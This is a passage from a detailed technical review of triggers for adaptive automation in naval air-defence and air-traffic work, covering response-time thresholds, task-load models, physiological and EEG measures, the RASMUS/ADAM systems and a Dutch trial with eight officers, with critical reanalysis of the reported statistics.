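The fault lies in the choice of the standard error, which measures how precisely the data fix the officer's average. It equals the standard deviation, a measure of how widely single responses are spread, divided by the square root of the number of responses:

threshold = mean + *s*/√*n*

As the system records more responses, *n* grows and the standard error shrinks towards zero, even though the officer's responses vary as much as before. The threshold therefore falls towards the average, and in a symmetrical distribution half of all responses are slower than the average.

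The following figures are illustrative and do not come from the Dutch data. In this example, the response times of an officer who is coping normally follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 32.9 seconds and a standard deviation of 15 seconds.

| Responses recorded | Standard error | Threshold | Ordinary responses above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5.0 s | 37.9 s | 37% |
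| 25 | 3.0 s | 35.9 s | 42% |
| 100 | 1.5 s | 34.4 s | 46% |
| 400 | 0.75 s | 33.7 s | 48% |

With 25 responses, the threshold is the one in the Dutch example, and about 42% of ordinary responses would exceed it. The more responses the system recorded, the more often it would step in unnecessarily. A different standard deviation would change the thresholds but not the percentages, because the threshold always lies 1/√*n* standard deviations above the mean, where *n* is the number of recorded responses. A threshold based on the standard deviation itself would avoid this problem. If it were set one standard deviation above the mean, at 47.9 seconds, about 16% of ordinary responses would exceed it, however many the system had recorded.

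Real response times are unlikely to be symmetrically distributed, because they can't fall below zero but a busy officer can leave a signal unanswered for a very long time. A few long delays pull the mean up, which would explain why more than half of the recorded answers were faster than the band and only a third were slower. A third is still a large share for a trigger meant to detect overload. No one can tell from the recordings how many of those seven slow answers came during real overload. The second scenario also supplied part of the data for the average, which makes the test easier than one on new data.

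The 2007 paper describes the rule in two slightly different ways. In one passage, any single response above the threshold is a trigger, and in another the average response has to reach it. Averaging would reduce false alarms. In the illustration, the mean of nine ordinary responses would exceed 35.9 seconds about 27% of the time, compared with 42% for a single response. But averaging would also make the system slower to trigger, because the ninth signal in the plotted run doesn't appear until 635 seconds after the start.

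Signals are also unevenly spaced. The same plot shows a gap of more than seven minutes and, later, five signals within seven seconds. During the gap the system gets no information about the officer's workload. When several signals arrive together, the last has to wait while the officer deals with the others, so even an officer working at full speed will seem slow. De Greef and Arciszewski had suspected that signals might be too infrequent, and they concluded from the recordings that the rule could trigger help occasionally but needed more information to be useful. They also noticed one delay, at 605 seconds, that seemed to warrant help but fell inside the band.

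They later added a second measure of performance, the number of differences between the human view and the machine view. If this number keeps growing, the officer is probably falling behind. Earlier work at TNO had suggested that officers' ratings of their own workload rose and fell with the density of signals. But a difference can also occur because the officer disagrees with the machine, as with the label "suspect", so the number could rise when many ships are ambiguous, even if the officer is keeping up.

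### Neerincx's model of task load

The Dutch hybrid uses a model by Mark Neerincx, another TNO researcher, for the load that the situation imposes. His *Cognitive task load analysis* (2003) describes the demands of a job with three factors. These factors form the axes of a cube in which each activity has a position, and some corners indicate problems.

The oldest factor is time occupied, the percentage of available time that tasks fill. Planners commonly assume it should not exceed 70 to 80%.

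A second factor is the level of information processing, which Neerincx took from the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen. At the skill-based level, people act almost automatically, as when an officer sees at a glance that an airliner is still in its airway. Rule-based work follows a known procedure, such as the one for challenging an approaching aircraft. Knowledge-based work requires analysis and planning because no procedure fits, for example when an unknown aircraft keeps circling at the edge of the sector. This level places the heaviest load on working memory.

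Task-set switching is the third factor. A task set consists of a goal, the knowledge needed to reach it and the objects involved, and switching between sets takes time and effort. An officer who alternates between guiding a helicopter and identifying aircraft has to recall the state of the job being resumed at each switch. The factors also affect one another, since difficult work and frequent switches make tasks take longer and so increase the time occupied.

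The danger depends on how long a load lasts, which a trigger based only on current load does not measure. Neerincx writes that momentary overload can occur at any time, while underload appears only after a certain period. The performance of operators who do nothing but monitor continuously can decline after ten minutes. When time occupied and task switching are both high, operators can also experience cognitive lock-up, a reluctance to leave the current task for a more urgent one.

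The evidence for the model came mostly from ship control centres, where crews run engines and fight fires and floods. Neerincx reports that performance in a full-scale simulator of a Dutch frigate's control centre fell substantially in the problem regions of the cube. TNO's *System Design & Cognitive Task Load* (2009) gives measurements from three air defence frigates, whose crews worked through three scenarios designed with the model.

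| Scenario | Time occupied | Task switches per minute | Average level of processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 48% | 1.57 | 1.62 |
| Typical | 84% | 0.78 | 2.75 |
| Extreme | 79% | 2.14 | 2.93 |

These figures support using all three factors. The "typical" scenario would seem harder than the "extreme" one if judged only by time occupied, and the "optimal" scenario would seem harder than the "typical" one if judged only by switching. TNO also planned an experiment with about 60 participants in which it would measure the factors in real time and use them to switch a ship's support system between manual work, advice and automatic action.

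### Track counts and forecasts

De Greef and Arciszewski estimate the three factors from the combat management system's complete list of tracks, because the system can't directly measure how much of an officer's time is occupied or how hard the officer is thinking. They use the total number of tracks to estimate time occupied, the number of different objects and tasks to estimate switching, and the number of unknown, suspect and hostile tracks to estimate the level of information processing. They expect switching between tracks within the same task to be less demanding than switching between tasks, such as from classification to engagement.

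These substitutes are easy to obtain and always available, but rough. More tracks mean both more work and more switching, so two of the three factors will usually rise together, whereas in TNO's measurements on frigates they sometimes moved in opposite directions. De Greef and Arciszewski propose weights for the different kinds of switch and track but give no values. Without them, the counts can show that one scene should be harder than another, but not at which point the officer needs help.

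De Greef and Arciszewski also changed their view of which tracks are hard. In 2007, they rated pending, friendly and neutral tracks as skill-based, hostile tracks as rule-based, and unknown, suspect and "assumed friendly" tracks as knowledge-based. Two years later they moved hostile tracks to the most demanding group, reasoning that in current operations a hostile track often does not attack, so the officer cannot simply follow a procedure. Their later count of difficult tracks also leaves out those assumed to be friendly. Neither classification was based on measurements of officers' effort on each kind of track.

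The system can use each track's course and speed to estimate how many tracks will be in an officer's sector a few minutes later. If the sector extends to 38 nautical miles, a group of aircraft approaching at 480 knots from 62 miles will enter it in three minutes. The machine could then take over some routine tracks before the group arrives. The estimate assumes that the aircraft keep their course and speed, which is reasonable for airliners but much less so for an attacker. It also can't include contacts that the sensors first detect inside the sector.

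Air traffic researchers have pursued the same aim. In *Adaptive Automation Based on Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making*, IJtsma, Borst and colleagues observe that most adaptive systems add support only after the controller's workload has risen, and they designed a trigger meant to act earlier.

Any trigger based on track counts must account for the effect of its own switches. In the example with thirty tracks, the switch left the officer with nine to identify. Suppose the system helps when the officer has more than 20. If it counts only the officer's tracks, the count falls to nine as soon as the machine takes over the other 21, and the system may then return them. The count jumps back to 30 and the cycle repeats. Counting every track in the sector prevents this, but then the count cannot show whether the help was enough. The usual engineering remedy is to use two thresholds, for example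 to start helping above 20 tracks and stop only when the whole sector has fallen below 14.

Even a well-timed switch takes some of the operator's attention. Giele, Mioch and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamic Task Allocation for Human-robot Teams*, included this demand in a design for one person working with one robot. Their model uses Neerincx's measure of task load, but it also accounts for the effort of coordinating a new division of tasks before it changes the robot's autonomy.

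### Combining performance with task load

Performance measures and track counts make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The number of tracks can rise before the officer falls behind, but it doesn't reflect differences between officers, such as a rested expert and an exhausted beginner. Response times do reflect these differences, although there are few of them and they show a problem late. De Greef and Arciszewski expect more tracks, or more difficult ones, to increase the load first and affect performance later, if at all.

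The combination can also help the system choose what kind of support to give. In their 2009 chapter, a "pending" track is one the operator has not yet had time to look at. Many such tracks suggest a shortage of time, so the machine can help by making the first identifications. An "unknown" track is one about which too little information exists. If there are many of these, the machine probably lacks the same data as the operator, and sending a helicopter to look may do more good than switching control to the machine.

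A designer must still choose a rule for combining the measures, and the chapter gives no formula for it. If the system acts only when the sector is crowded and the officer's answers are slow, it will raise fewer false alarms, but it must wait for the later of the two warnings and so loses the advantage of the forecast. If either warning is enough, help arrives early, but the system also raises all the false alarms of the response-time rule. As a compromise, a forecast of heavy traffic could lower the response-time threshold, so that the system reacts sooner to a delay when more work is coming.

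### Students with 9, 19 and 34 tracks

To test whether track counts reflect workload, the researchers gave 18 university students (ten men and eight women, average age 25) a simplified naval workstation. The students had to monitor, classify and identify every aircraft and vessel within 38 nautical miles. They could question the contacts, an air controller or the coastguard by text chat, and an experimenter typed the answers. If a track dived towards the ship, they had to follow a set procedure to destroy it.

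Each student worked through three scenarios, in varied order to balance out practice effects. The easiest had 9 tracks, one of which showed hostile behavior, the middle one had 19 with 7 hostile, and the hardest had 34 with 16 hostile. Every 100 seconds the students rated their workload from one (low) to five (high), while an eye tracker recorded their pupils and gaze. Logging failed for one student, leaving usable ratings from 17.

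The ratings rose from the first scenario to the second and from the second to the third, and both increases were statistically significant. *Eye Movement as Indicators of Mental Workload to Trigger Adaptive Automation* (de Greef, Lafeber and colleagues, 2009), another account of the experiment, reports that differences between the scenarios accounted for about 92% of the variation in the ratings once the analysis had removed each student's general tendency to give high or low scores.

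De Greef and Arciszewski conclude that the number of tracks and the number behaving unusually are both good indicators of difficulty. The experiment supports this for the two together but cannot separate their effects, because hostile tracks also rose as a share of the total, from 11% to 37% to 47%. Perhaps 34 airliners behaving normally would have caused little strain. To test this, the researchers would have needed at least one scenario with many easy tracks and one with a few hard ones.

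The differences between the scenarios were also much larger than those a trigger has to detect. The third scenario had almost four times as many tracks as the first, whereas a working system must detect when one person's load passes a limit during a single watch, perhaps as the count rises from 22 to 26. The students had also been told to identify every track in range, which left them little freedom to ignore some.

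### Eight naval officers without adaptive help

Professionals behaved differently in a Dutch trial with eight naval officers. The trial mainly compared adaptive with non-adaptive runs, but de Greef and Arciszewski also analysed the non-adaptive runs separately to see how officers coped with harder scenarios without extra help from the machine. Four participants were warfare officers with the rank of lieutenant commander, and four were assistants with the rank of chief petty officer. Each worked alone at four touch screens connected to a simulated ship. They had to build a complete picture of the surroundings, defend the ship, set its course and direct a helicopter.

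The scenarios lasted about 20 minutes and were all meant to be demanding. Two involved conventional air and surface warfare at a time of high tension. The other two involved smuggling among civilian traffic, with a possible terrorist attack, and had a larger share of ambiguous tracks.

The officers fell further behind in the smuggling scenarios. More tracks were pending at any moment, the officers took longer to respond to identification signals, and more signals were waiting for an answer. The researchers divided each run into 16 equal periods. The extra unanswered signals appeared mainly in the first three periods, and the extra ambiguous tracks were concentrated in the first four. This overlap suggests that a trigger could use the track list to detect when an officer is likely to fall behind.

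The officers' own workload ratings, however, did not differ significantly between the two kinds of scenario (*p* = 0.31). Officers rated their workload every 80 seconds, from one for boredom to five for overload. The scores were similar even though the researchers counted each missed rating as a five, which should have raised the average if officers in the harder scenarios had been too busy to answer.

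De Greef and Arciszewski explain the result with a theory by Veltman and Jansen, who argued in 2004 that people can respond to rising demands by trying harder or by lowering their goals. The officers seem to have lowered their goals. They concentrated on a smaller area around the ship, left some distant contacts unidentified and accepted the risk. This kept their effort at a level they could sustain, which is sensible for people who stand eight-hour watches and cannot know how long a busy period will last. One officer admitted he should have given the top rating during long stretches, because he had left tracks unidentified.

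This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from unfinished work and the officer's remark, and did not measure where the officers directed their attention. The study design may also explain part of the difference from the students, since all the officers' scenarios were heavy, while the students' ranged from nearly empty to overloaded.

The result for signal counts is also less certain than its very low *p*-value suggests. The comparison has 154 error degrees of freedom, which implies more independent observations than eight officers can supply. The analysis probably treated different periods of the same run as unrelated, but an officer with a backlog in one period usually still has one in the next. The comparison of response times has 12 error degrees of freedom and was significant only at the 5% level. The lack of a difference in the ratings is, if anything, more convincing,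 because the analysis showed none despite its tendency to show differences too easily.

A system that waited for the officers to report overload would have given no additional help in the harder scenarios. De Greef and Arciszewski therefore advise designers to include at least some performance measures. These measures also come late, because they detect work the officer has already dropped, but they indicate which work the machine could usefully take over. If an officer has stopped looking at distant traffic, the machine could identify that traffic at VETO while the officer concentrates on the area near the ship. The identification safety range would remain as a safeguard for any contact that neither had identified.

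Performance also differed by rank, with the warfare officers leaving more signals unanswered than the assistants, mainly in the smuggling scenarios. De Greef and Arciszewski attribute this to training, in which assistants learn to complete the whole picture, while warfare officers learn to deal with the tracks that might be dangerous and normally have an assistant for the rest. In the trial each worked alone, so nobody picked up the easy tracks that the warfare officers passed over. With only four people in each group, personal habits could account for some of the difference.

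If the explanation is right, a backlog of ten signals could mean that an assistant is overloaded, but that a warfare officer is prioritizing as usual. A common threshold would give warfare officers more help than they needed, or assistants too little. The 2007 rule compared each officer with his or her own past performance. A count of open signals needs a similar baseline for each post. The baseline would also have to change with the crew on watch, because a warfare officer whose assistant is busy elsewhere has both people's work to do.

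## Triggers taken from the body and from estimates of mental state

A backlog of unanswered signals is an indirect sign of an officer's condition, and it appears only after performance has begun to decline. Some researchers therefore measure heart rate, breathing, blinking, pupil size and the brain's electrical activity, all of which can change with mental effort. Sensors record these continuously, so the system does not have to interrupt the officer with questions or set an extra task. The sensors also supply data on quiet watches, when an officer is only monitoring the screen and does too little for the system to judge performance.

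Veltman and Jansen (2006), in *The role of operator state assessment in adaptive automation*, describe a TNO test in which a wrist device prompted Dutch naval operators for a rating every 90 seconds. Ratings were missing in 11 of 30 runs, and seven of the gaps fell in periods of heavy information load, such as an attack. The researchers saw this as a practical argument for bodily measures, since a heart-rate sensor keeps recording at such moments. Even so, they concluded that the bodily measures they had tried were unlikely to be useful for adaptive automation.

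### The adaptive operator

Veltman and Jansen's main objection follows from their theory that people meet rising demands by trying harder or lowering their goals. In their model, operators compare their performance with a goal and work more intensively if it falls short. More intensive work requires a suitable bodily state, which a tired person can reach only with extra effort, which adds to the fatigue. Veltman and Jansen compare this process to a car's cruise control, which adjusts the engine until the car reaches the required speed, except that a person can also change the goal.

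Bodily measures reflect effort, which can differ from the demands of the work. A well-trained officer may handle extra tracks without any more effort. An officer who has given up on distant contacts may have a steady heart rate while the backlog grows. Effort can also rise when little is happening, for example when a new report of an aircraft's position contradicts earlier ones and the officer has to check them all.

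High effort may also mean that the officer is coping. If several aircraft approach and the officer concentrates harder, the machine detects the effort and takes over identifying some of them. The officer then relaxes, so the machine hands the tracks back, and effort rises again as the officer catches up on them. Veltman and Jansen thought that two adaptive systems, the officer and the machine, were unlikely to work properly together in this way. They had not tested such a pairing, and they acknowledged promising results from systems triggered by brain activity, although mostly when workload was low.

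Bodily measures also respond with a delay. Heart rate can change within a few seconds, but one common measure of heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between beats, takes about 15 seconds. Most are noisy as well, and averaging them over a longer period to remove the noise delays the trigger further.

### Bodily measures from nine naval operators

Twelve operators took part in the TNO test, and the analysis covered five principal warfare officers and four air defence operators. Each worked through three scenarios while sensors recorded heart activity, breathing and blinking. The researchers combined seven measures into one score for every four-second period. A measure added one point if its reading was among the 20% of its readings that indicated the highest workload, or two points if it was among the top 10%, so the score could range from 0 to 14.

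The workload estimate jumped between neighbouring periods much faster than workload could plausibly have changed. Even when averaged over 90 seconds, it showed no clear relation to the number of tactical events. The separate measures also disagreed. Among the warfare officers, heart rate indicated high effort in the third scenario, while heart-rate variability indicated low effort. This may be because people breathe in quickly and out slowly when they talk, which increases heart-rate variability and can hide the decrease that effort normally causes. This is a serious drawback in a command centre, where officers talk for much of the watch.

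However, the test was a poor trial of overload detection because workload stayed within the normal range in all three scenarios, leaving little change to detect. The scoring method also labelled a tenth of all values "high" whether or not anyone was overloaded. During one attack, an air defence operator's score stayed high for about 40 seconds, and the operator's own ratings were high too.

Veltman and Jansen still saw a use for bodily measures when people stop adapting, for example when the task becomes much harder but the operator's effort does not increase. To detect this, a system needs information about both the task's demands and the operator's body. They also suggested gentler responses than taking over the main task, such as delaying unimportant messages or sending new work to a colleague. The measures could also show when someone has worked hard for too long and needs a rest.

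### Fixations and pupils

An eye tracker can sit below the screen, so nothing has to be attached to the officer. De Greef and colleagues used one in the student experiment with 9, 19 and 34 tracks and obtained usable eye data from 13 participants. They measured fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot, and saccades, the jumps between them.

The mean fixation on a track lasted 249 milliseconds in the easiest scenario, 288 in the middle one and 335 in the hardest, and all three values differed significantly. Pupil diameter averaged 4.96, 5.07 and 5.09 millimetres, respectively. It was significantly smaller in the easiest scenario than in the other two, but did not differ significantly between the middle and hardest scenarios, which an overload trigger has to distinguish. Saccade length and speed did not differ significantly between scenarios.

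The printed statistics for these tests contain errors. They give 69 error degrees of freedom, but 13 people in three scenarios provide only 24. The printed effect sizes also fit 24. For pupil diameter, where *F* = 3.72, the calculation is

effect size = 2*F*/(2*F* + 24) = 7.44/31.44 = 0.237,

which is the published value. With 69 degrees of freedom it would be 0.097. The corrected *p*-value for pupil diameter is about .04, not below .005 as printed, so the evidence is much weaker than it looks. The fixation result remains strong, with a *p*-value of about .0001.

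Even fixation time would be hard to use as a trigger without a personal baseline. The average rose by 86 milliseconds from the easiest scenario to the hardest, but the standard deviation within each scenario was between 109 and 131 milliseconds. One officer could average 290 milliseconds when relaxed and another could average the same when strained. The harder scenarios also contained more hostile tracks, and people may look longer at a track that is hard to judge. In that case, the eye tracker would add little to the information already in the system's track list.

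Light and caffeine can also affect pupil size, and de Greef and colleagues point out that nobody can expect a sailor on watch to give up coffee. They recommend combining several bodily measures and relying on those measures when they agree.

### RASMUS

The German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE designed RASMUS (Real-time Assessment of Multidimensional User State) with these difficulties in mind. The system runs with a simplified simulation of naval air surveillance in which users identify contacts, enter new ones, and warn or engage hostile aircraft. Its designers accepted Veltman and Jansen's argument and do not let bodily measures trigger help. RASMUS first checks for a drop in performance, which it records when a user completes a task incorrectly or misses its time limit. It examines the user's state only after detecting a drop, to find a likely cause.

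The concept covers six kinds of state, including motivation and emotion. The first working version diagnoses three problems.

| Problem | Rule |
|---|---|
| High workload | At least three of five indicators are critical: low heart-rate variability, fast breathing, large pupils, many mouse clicks, many tasks |
| Fatigue from monotonous work | Most of the same indicators are critical in the opposite direction |
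| Misplaced attention | The user works on a less important task while a more important one waits, or misses a task with nothing else to do |

RASMUS averages the three bodily measures over 30 seconds and compares them with a two-minute baseline recorded at the start of the session. A measure becomes critical when it differs from the baseline by more than one standard deviation in the relevant direction. The designers require several indicators to agree because individual ones proved unreliable. When they repeated an earlier experiment with the same participants a year later, some measures that had worked well for a person the first time worked poorly the second time.

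The majority rule gives bodily measures less influence than the list of sensors suggests. When a user has many tasks and clicks often, the system needs only one bodily indicator to diagnose high workload. Two of the three bodily measures also come from the same chest strap, so a badly fitted strap can spoil both.

The designers validated the rules by pausing the simulation at every drop in performance and asking users to rate their state. In the first study, with 12 participants, users reported significantly higher workload when RASMUS had diagnosed high workload. The designers then adjusted the thresholds to fit these data better and tested both versions on 15 new participants, who had 79 drops in performance between them. The original rules identified 64% of the cases that users rated as high workload and correctly ruled out high workload in 65% of the others. The adjusted rules, which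 the designers had fitted too closely to the first group, achieved 61% and 57%, which was not significantly better than chance.

The percentages for the original rules imply that users rated their workload as high in 28 of the 79 cases. RASMUS would then have diagnosed high workload 36 times and agreed with the user in only 18 of them. That 50% agreement is still better than the 35% that random diagnoses would achieve. Some of the disagreement may come from the ratings, since users can misjudge their own state and the analysis had to divide a 15-point scale into "high" and "not high".

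RASMUS waits for performance to drop, so it cannot prevent the first failure. Its designers accept this because they think early help could interfere with the user's own adjustments and encourage over-reliance. They treat a drop in performance as clear evidence that self-regulation has failed, which is doubtful because lowering a goal is itself a form of self-regulation in Veltman and Jansen's model. The Dutch officers who left distant contacts unidentified would have missed RASMUS's time limits, although their priorities were sensible. RASMUS can also check answers in the simulation because the simulation contains the correct answer to every task. On a real ship, it could detect late work but usually not wrong work.

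The institute has since supported research on emotional states at the University of Stuttgart. The project groups users by how emotion affects their performance, but it still had to develop and validate a real-time diagnosis.

### How ADAM chooses the help

An officer who misses a contact because of overload needs different help from one who is drowsy. Taking work away could make the drowsy officer's problem worse. ADAM (Advanced Dynamic Adaptation Management), a companion program to RASMUS, uses the diagnosis to choose which help to give. It acts only if performance drops while the officer is in at least one critical state and a suitable kind of help is available.

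ADAM first sets an objective, such as reducing the number of tasks, and then checks which kinds of help could achieve it in the current situation. For example, automation will not solve the problem if workload is high because the user is inexperienced and there are few tasks to remove. ADAM then chooses the help, adjusts it to the situation, starts it and monitors the result.

When workload is high, the prototype automatically identifies new contacts outside the identification safety range and leaves the more urgent tasks to the user. It marks each automatic label with a red badge, which stays until the user checks the label. This resembles the Dutch VETO level, except that the user must eventually confirm every label, so some of the work is only postponed. When the user's attention is misplaced, an arrow attached to the mouse pointer points to the most important contact. When the user is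 fatigued, the system sounds an alarm, since a drowsy user might not notice anything on the screen.

ADAM also has rules for ending its help. The arrow disappears when the user selects the contact. Automatic identification stops when workload is no longer critical, but contacts that already have a label keep it. Removing those labels would suddenly leave the user with the whole backlog, and automatic identification might have to restart immediately. RASMUS ignores further drops in performance for a set time after each intervention, which prevents rapid switching.

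Three people who tried the prototype mostly approved of its timing, but two said the help sometimes seemed to appear at random. One had not noticed the automatic identification start and was surprised to find labels changed. A programming fault also prevented a user from engaging a hostile contact. RASMUS recorded a drop in performance and ADAM raised an alarm, although the user had done everything correctly. Three users are too few to judge the design, but a later German study with more people compared the effects of five kinds of help.

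### An aid triggered by brain activity

In a closed loop, the operator's measured state triggers help directly, and that help then affects the state. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) tested such a loop with 12 air traffic control students in Toulouse who were completing three years of training. EEG, or electroencephalography, records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Increasing workload typically strengthens slow theta waves at the front of the head and weakens the somewhat faster alpha waves further back.

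Before the test, each student handled three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic while their EEG was recorded. A program used these recordings to find the EEG features that best separated the two conditions for that student, then set a personal threshold. It classified an average of 75% of the samples correctly when checked on the same calibration recordings. During the test, it averaged the workload index over 30 seconds and turned on the aid whenever the index exceeded the threshold.

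The aid changed the radar display but left all control decisions to the student. It hid non-critical alerts, removed aircraft that would not enter the sector, highlighted the aircraft that was calling by radio and made collision warnings more noticeable. Each student completed one 15-minute scenario with the aid available and a similar one without it. Each scenario began with five easy minutes and ended with five hard ones, and the analysis excluded the transition between them.

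| Comparison | Result | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Number of activations, hard against easy traffic | More in hard traffic | .04 |
| EEG workload index in hard traffic, with against without the aid | Lower with the aid | .04 |
| EEG workload index in easy traffic, with against without the aid | No significant difference | .95 |
| Reaction times, adjusted for the number of aircraft | Shorter with the aid | .045 |
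| Students' own workload ratings | Lower with the aid, but not significantly | .068 |

The pattern is what a working closed loop should produce, and the reaction times show a benefit outside the EEG. But the evidence is fragile, because the study made seven main comparisons with only 12 people, and none of the significant results would remain so after a standard correction for that many tests. The study also used the EEG index both to trigger the aid and to measure its success.

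More importantly, the experiment compared the aid only with no aid, and a cleaner display might help in hard traffic whatever turns it on. To show that the EEG triggered the aid at useful moments, the researchers would have needed a condition in which the aid appeared just as often but at times unrelated to the student's brain activity. A condition in which a simple count of aircraft triggered the aid would have shown whether EEG was the better trigger.

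Studies of earlier closed-loop systems reported similar benefits. Aricò and colleagues describe two laboratory systems from 1999 and 2000 that used EEG to switch a tracking task between manual and automatic control, and a 2005 study that applied an EEG workload index in a simulation of the Aegis combat system. In a more realistic trial from 2014, four air traffic control experts thought they performed better with adaptive help, but the difference was not significant.

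### New people and new tasks

Outside the laboratory, a trigger has to work for people and situations that were not in its training data. The size of this problem is easy to miss. *In-Ear SpO2 for Classification of Cognitive Workload* (2021) estimated workload during a memory task from an in-ear sensor that measured blood oxygen. When the researchers mixed five-second samples from all participants and tested the program on a random part of them, it distinguished four levels of difficulty with 94.2% accuracy. They then trained it on seven people and tested it on the eighth, repeating this for each participant. Accuracy averaged 66.9% and ranged from 34% to 97%, even though the program now had to distinguish only the easiest level from the hardest, where chance accuracy is 50%. The first result is weak evidence of how the program would perform with a new officer, because it had been trained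 on other samples from the same people.

Fatigue estimates can also become inaccurate when the task changes, and operators in a command centre can face both monotonous and demanding work in one watch. *Application of EEG-based Passive Mental Fatigue Detection Model to an Active Fatigue* (2023) tested a program trained to recognise fatigue from monotonous work. Its fatigue score followed people's own reports of tiredness over the course of the experiment. But the score was higher during simple mental arithmetic than during complex arithmetic, so the program could not accurately detect fatigue from demanding work.

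A measurement that rises with workload may fall when workload becomes very high. In *fNIRS, EEG, ECG, and GSR reveal an effect of complex, dynamically changing environments* (Dybvik, Erichsen and colleagues, 2025), 30 people, mostly students, played Tetris at different speeds while responding to alarms. Brain activation, measured by blood oxygen near the brain's surface, rose with workload up to a point and then fell, possibly because players became tired or gave up. A trigger that treated low activation as spare capacity could therefore give more work to someone who was already overwhelmed. Heart and skin measurements barely differed between the games, although the players' performance clearly did.

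De Groot, de Heer and colleagues at Thales in the Netherlands tested a tool based on EEG and pulse measurements in several working security operations centres, as they describe in *Evaluation of Real-time Assessment of Human Operator Workload during a Simulated Crisis Situation*. Wearable sensors make such trials easier, but the program still has to learn what high workload looks like in each person. The students in Toulouse could work through six minutes of prepared traffic to calibrate it. A navy could do the same in a simulator ashore, but the Fraunhofer retest suggests that the calibration might not last. Recalibrating at the start of a watch would require easy and hard tasks on demand, and an officer who has just taken over a busy sector has no time for an exercise.

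## The Dutch trial with eight naval officers

The TNO group left bodily sensors out of its own design. In its main test, the group ran the hybrid trigger on a simulated warship with eight members of the Royal Netherlands Navy. TNO first reported the results in 2007. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, a 2010 journal article by De Greef, Arciszewski and Neerincx, presented the trial as a rare test outside the laboratory. The people and tasks came from the navy, but the ship's surroundings were simulated too.

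### Two days at the Basic-T

The four warfare officers and four assistants all had several years of operational experience. Each worked alone at a workstation called the Basic-T, named after the arrangement of its four touch screens. It had a top-down tactical picture, a display of the selected track's details, such as flight profile and radar emissions, and a chat console for contacting aircraft, the coastguard and the ship's own helicopter. An experimenter controlled the helicopter, answered most of the messages and stood in for the sailors who would normally operate the guns and the fire-control radar.

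According to de Greef and Arciszewski, the first day began with an explanation of the research and the theory behind it. The participants then practised on three scenarios of increasing complexity, the last almost as complex as those in the trial runs. On the second day they did one more practice scenario before the trial runs, and the researchers debriefed them after each run.

Each run lasted about 20 minutes. Two of the four scenarios were peace-enforcement situations close to conventional war, and the other two involved smuggling.

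Neerincx's 2009 lecture at Delft University of Technology, *Intelligent User Experience Engineering*, describes the comparison in more detail. The system stayed at CONSENT throughout in the fixed mode, but could take over work and give it back in the adaptive mode. The published statistics are consistent with 32 runs, four per participant, with half in each mode. Two observers, who held the same kinds of post as the warfare officers, also took part.

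The fixed mode was a fairly strong baseline because CONSENT already provides advice and signals, so any benefit of the adaptive mode was in addition to that help.

### What happened when the system stepped in

Most triggers came from the performance measures rather than the track counts, so help came mainly after an officer had begun to fall behind. The forecasting part of the hybrid design therefore had little effect on the result.

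Neerincx describes the switch as moving the borders between groups of tracks at different levels of automation. When the operator needs more help, the CONSENT and VETO groups grow. For example, the VETO group might contain only distant airliners at first and all airliners after a switch. In one of the lecture's design examples, the level of automation drops again when the number of pending tracks and tracks needing attention falls below a preset threshold.

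In this version of the design, the software takes the ship's assessment of a contact from the human view at every level of automation. At VETO and SYSTEM, the machine writes its own answers into that view, so the software needs to read only one record. But after a switch, the human view no longer contains only the officer's judgements. Comparing the two views is also of little use for a track whose identity the machine has entered in both.

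### Faster identification, little else changed

| Measure | Adaptive mode compared with fixed mode | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify tracks | Shorter | *F*(1, 28) = 12.0, *p* = .002 |
| Time to identify hostile tracks | Shorter | *F*(1, 19) = 4.66, *p* = .044 |
| Correctness | Unchanged | |
| Situation awareness, as observed | Unchanged | |
| Workload, as observed | Unchanged | |
| Workload, as rated by the participants | Unchanged | |
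| Trust | Unchanged | |

The 2010 article reports an "efficiency effect" of 60% overall and 65% in the asymmetrical scenarios, in which the opponent hides among civilians instead of fighting openly. It reports no negative side effects and concludes that adaptive automation could be valuable in future command systems. In his lecture, Neerincx defines efficiency as the resources a task requires, such as time or mental effort, and effectiveness as accuracy and completeness. By those definitions, the trial showed a gain in efficiency because officers saved time, but it showed no reduction in effort and no improvement in accuracy.

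The *p*-values are somewhat too low. The error term has 28 degrees of freedom, which is correct for 32 runs divided among four combinations of mode and scenario type only if a different person did each run. Because the same eight officers were compared across conditions, it should have seven. With the same *F* values and seven degrees of freedom, *p* would be about .01 for all tracks and about .07 for hostile ones. This correction is rough, since a proper analysis would also change the *F* values, and might raise them by removing the differences between fast and slow officers. The overall gain in speed would probably survive, but the result for hostile tracks is less secure.

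The extra benefit in the asymmetrical scenarios is also uncertain. If both kinds of scenario counted equally towards the 60%, the figure for the conventional ones was about 55%, ten points lower than for the asymmetrical ones. With only eight people, who took part in both sets of runs, that gap could easily be chance, although the theory does predict a larger benefit in the smuggling scenarios because they were harder.

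With only eight officers, the trial provides limited evidence that the mode had no effect on the unchanged measures. The average difference between modes would have to exceed one standard deviation of the officers' individual differences to have an 80% chance of being statistically significant. The trial could therefore have missed a moderate loss of situation awareness.

### Whose time the measure counts

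A computer that already has an answer for every track can label one almost instantly. If the average identification time includes those labels, it falls as soon as the computer takes over some tracks, even if the officer works no faster.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer needs 150 seconds to identify each of 30 contacts. The machine takes over 18 of them and labels them at once, and the officer still needs 150 seconds for each of the other 12. The new average is

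(18 × 0 + 12 × 150)/30 = 60 seconds,

a reduction of 60% with no change at all in the human's work.

The gain is still useful. A captain wants the contacts around the ship identified in time and may not care who does it, provided the labels are right. The unchanged correctness therefore matters more than the 60% gain, because it means the machine's speed didn't visibly reduce accuracy. But a large gain in speed was close to certain once the machine was allowed to identify tracks by itself, so it is weak evidence that the officers were better able to do their own part.

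The time to identify hostile tracks is more direct evidence on that question. If the participants still identified those tracks themselves, the shorter times suggest that they used their reduced workload to look at dangerous contacts sooner, which is the main purpose of the design. If the machine labelled some of them, the arithmetic above applies here too. The researchers could separate the two effects by comparing the times for each contact that a human identified in both modes of the same scenario. A simple average over all the tracks left to the officer would not separate them, because the machine takes the easy tracks and the remaining ones take longer to identify.

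The trigger and the measure of success also overlap. Slow answers and a growing number of open signals trigger the automation, which then removes the waiting tracks, so the backlog shrinks partly by definition.

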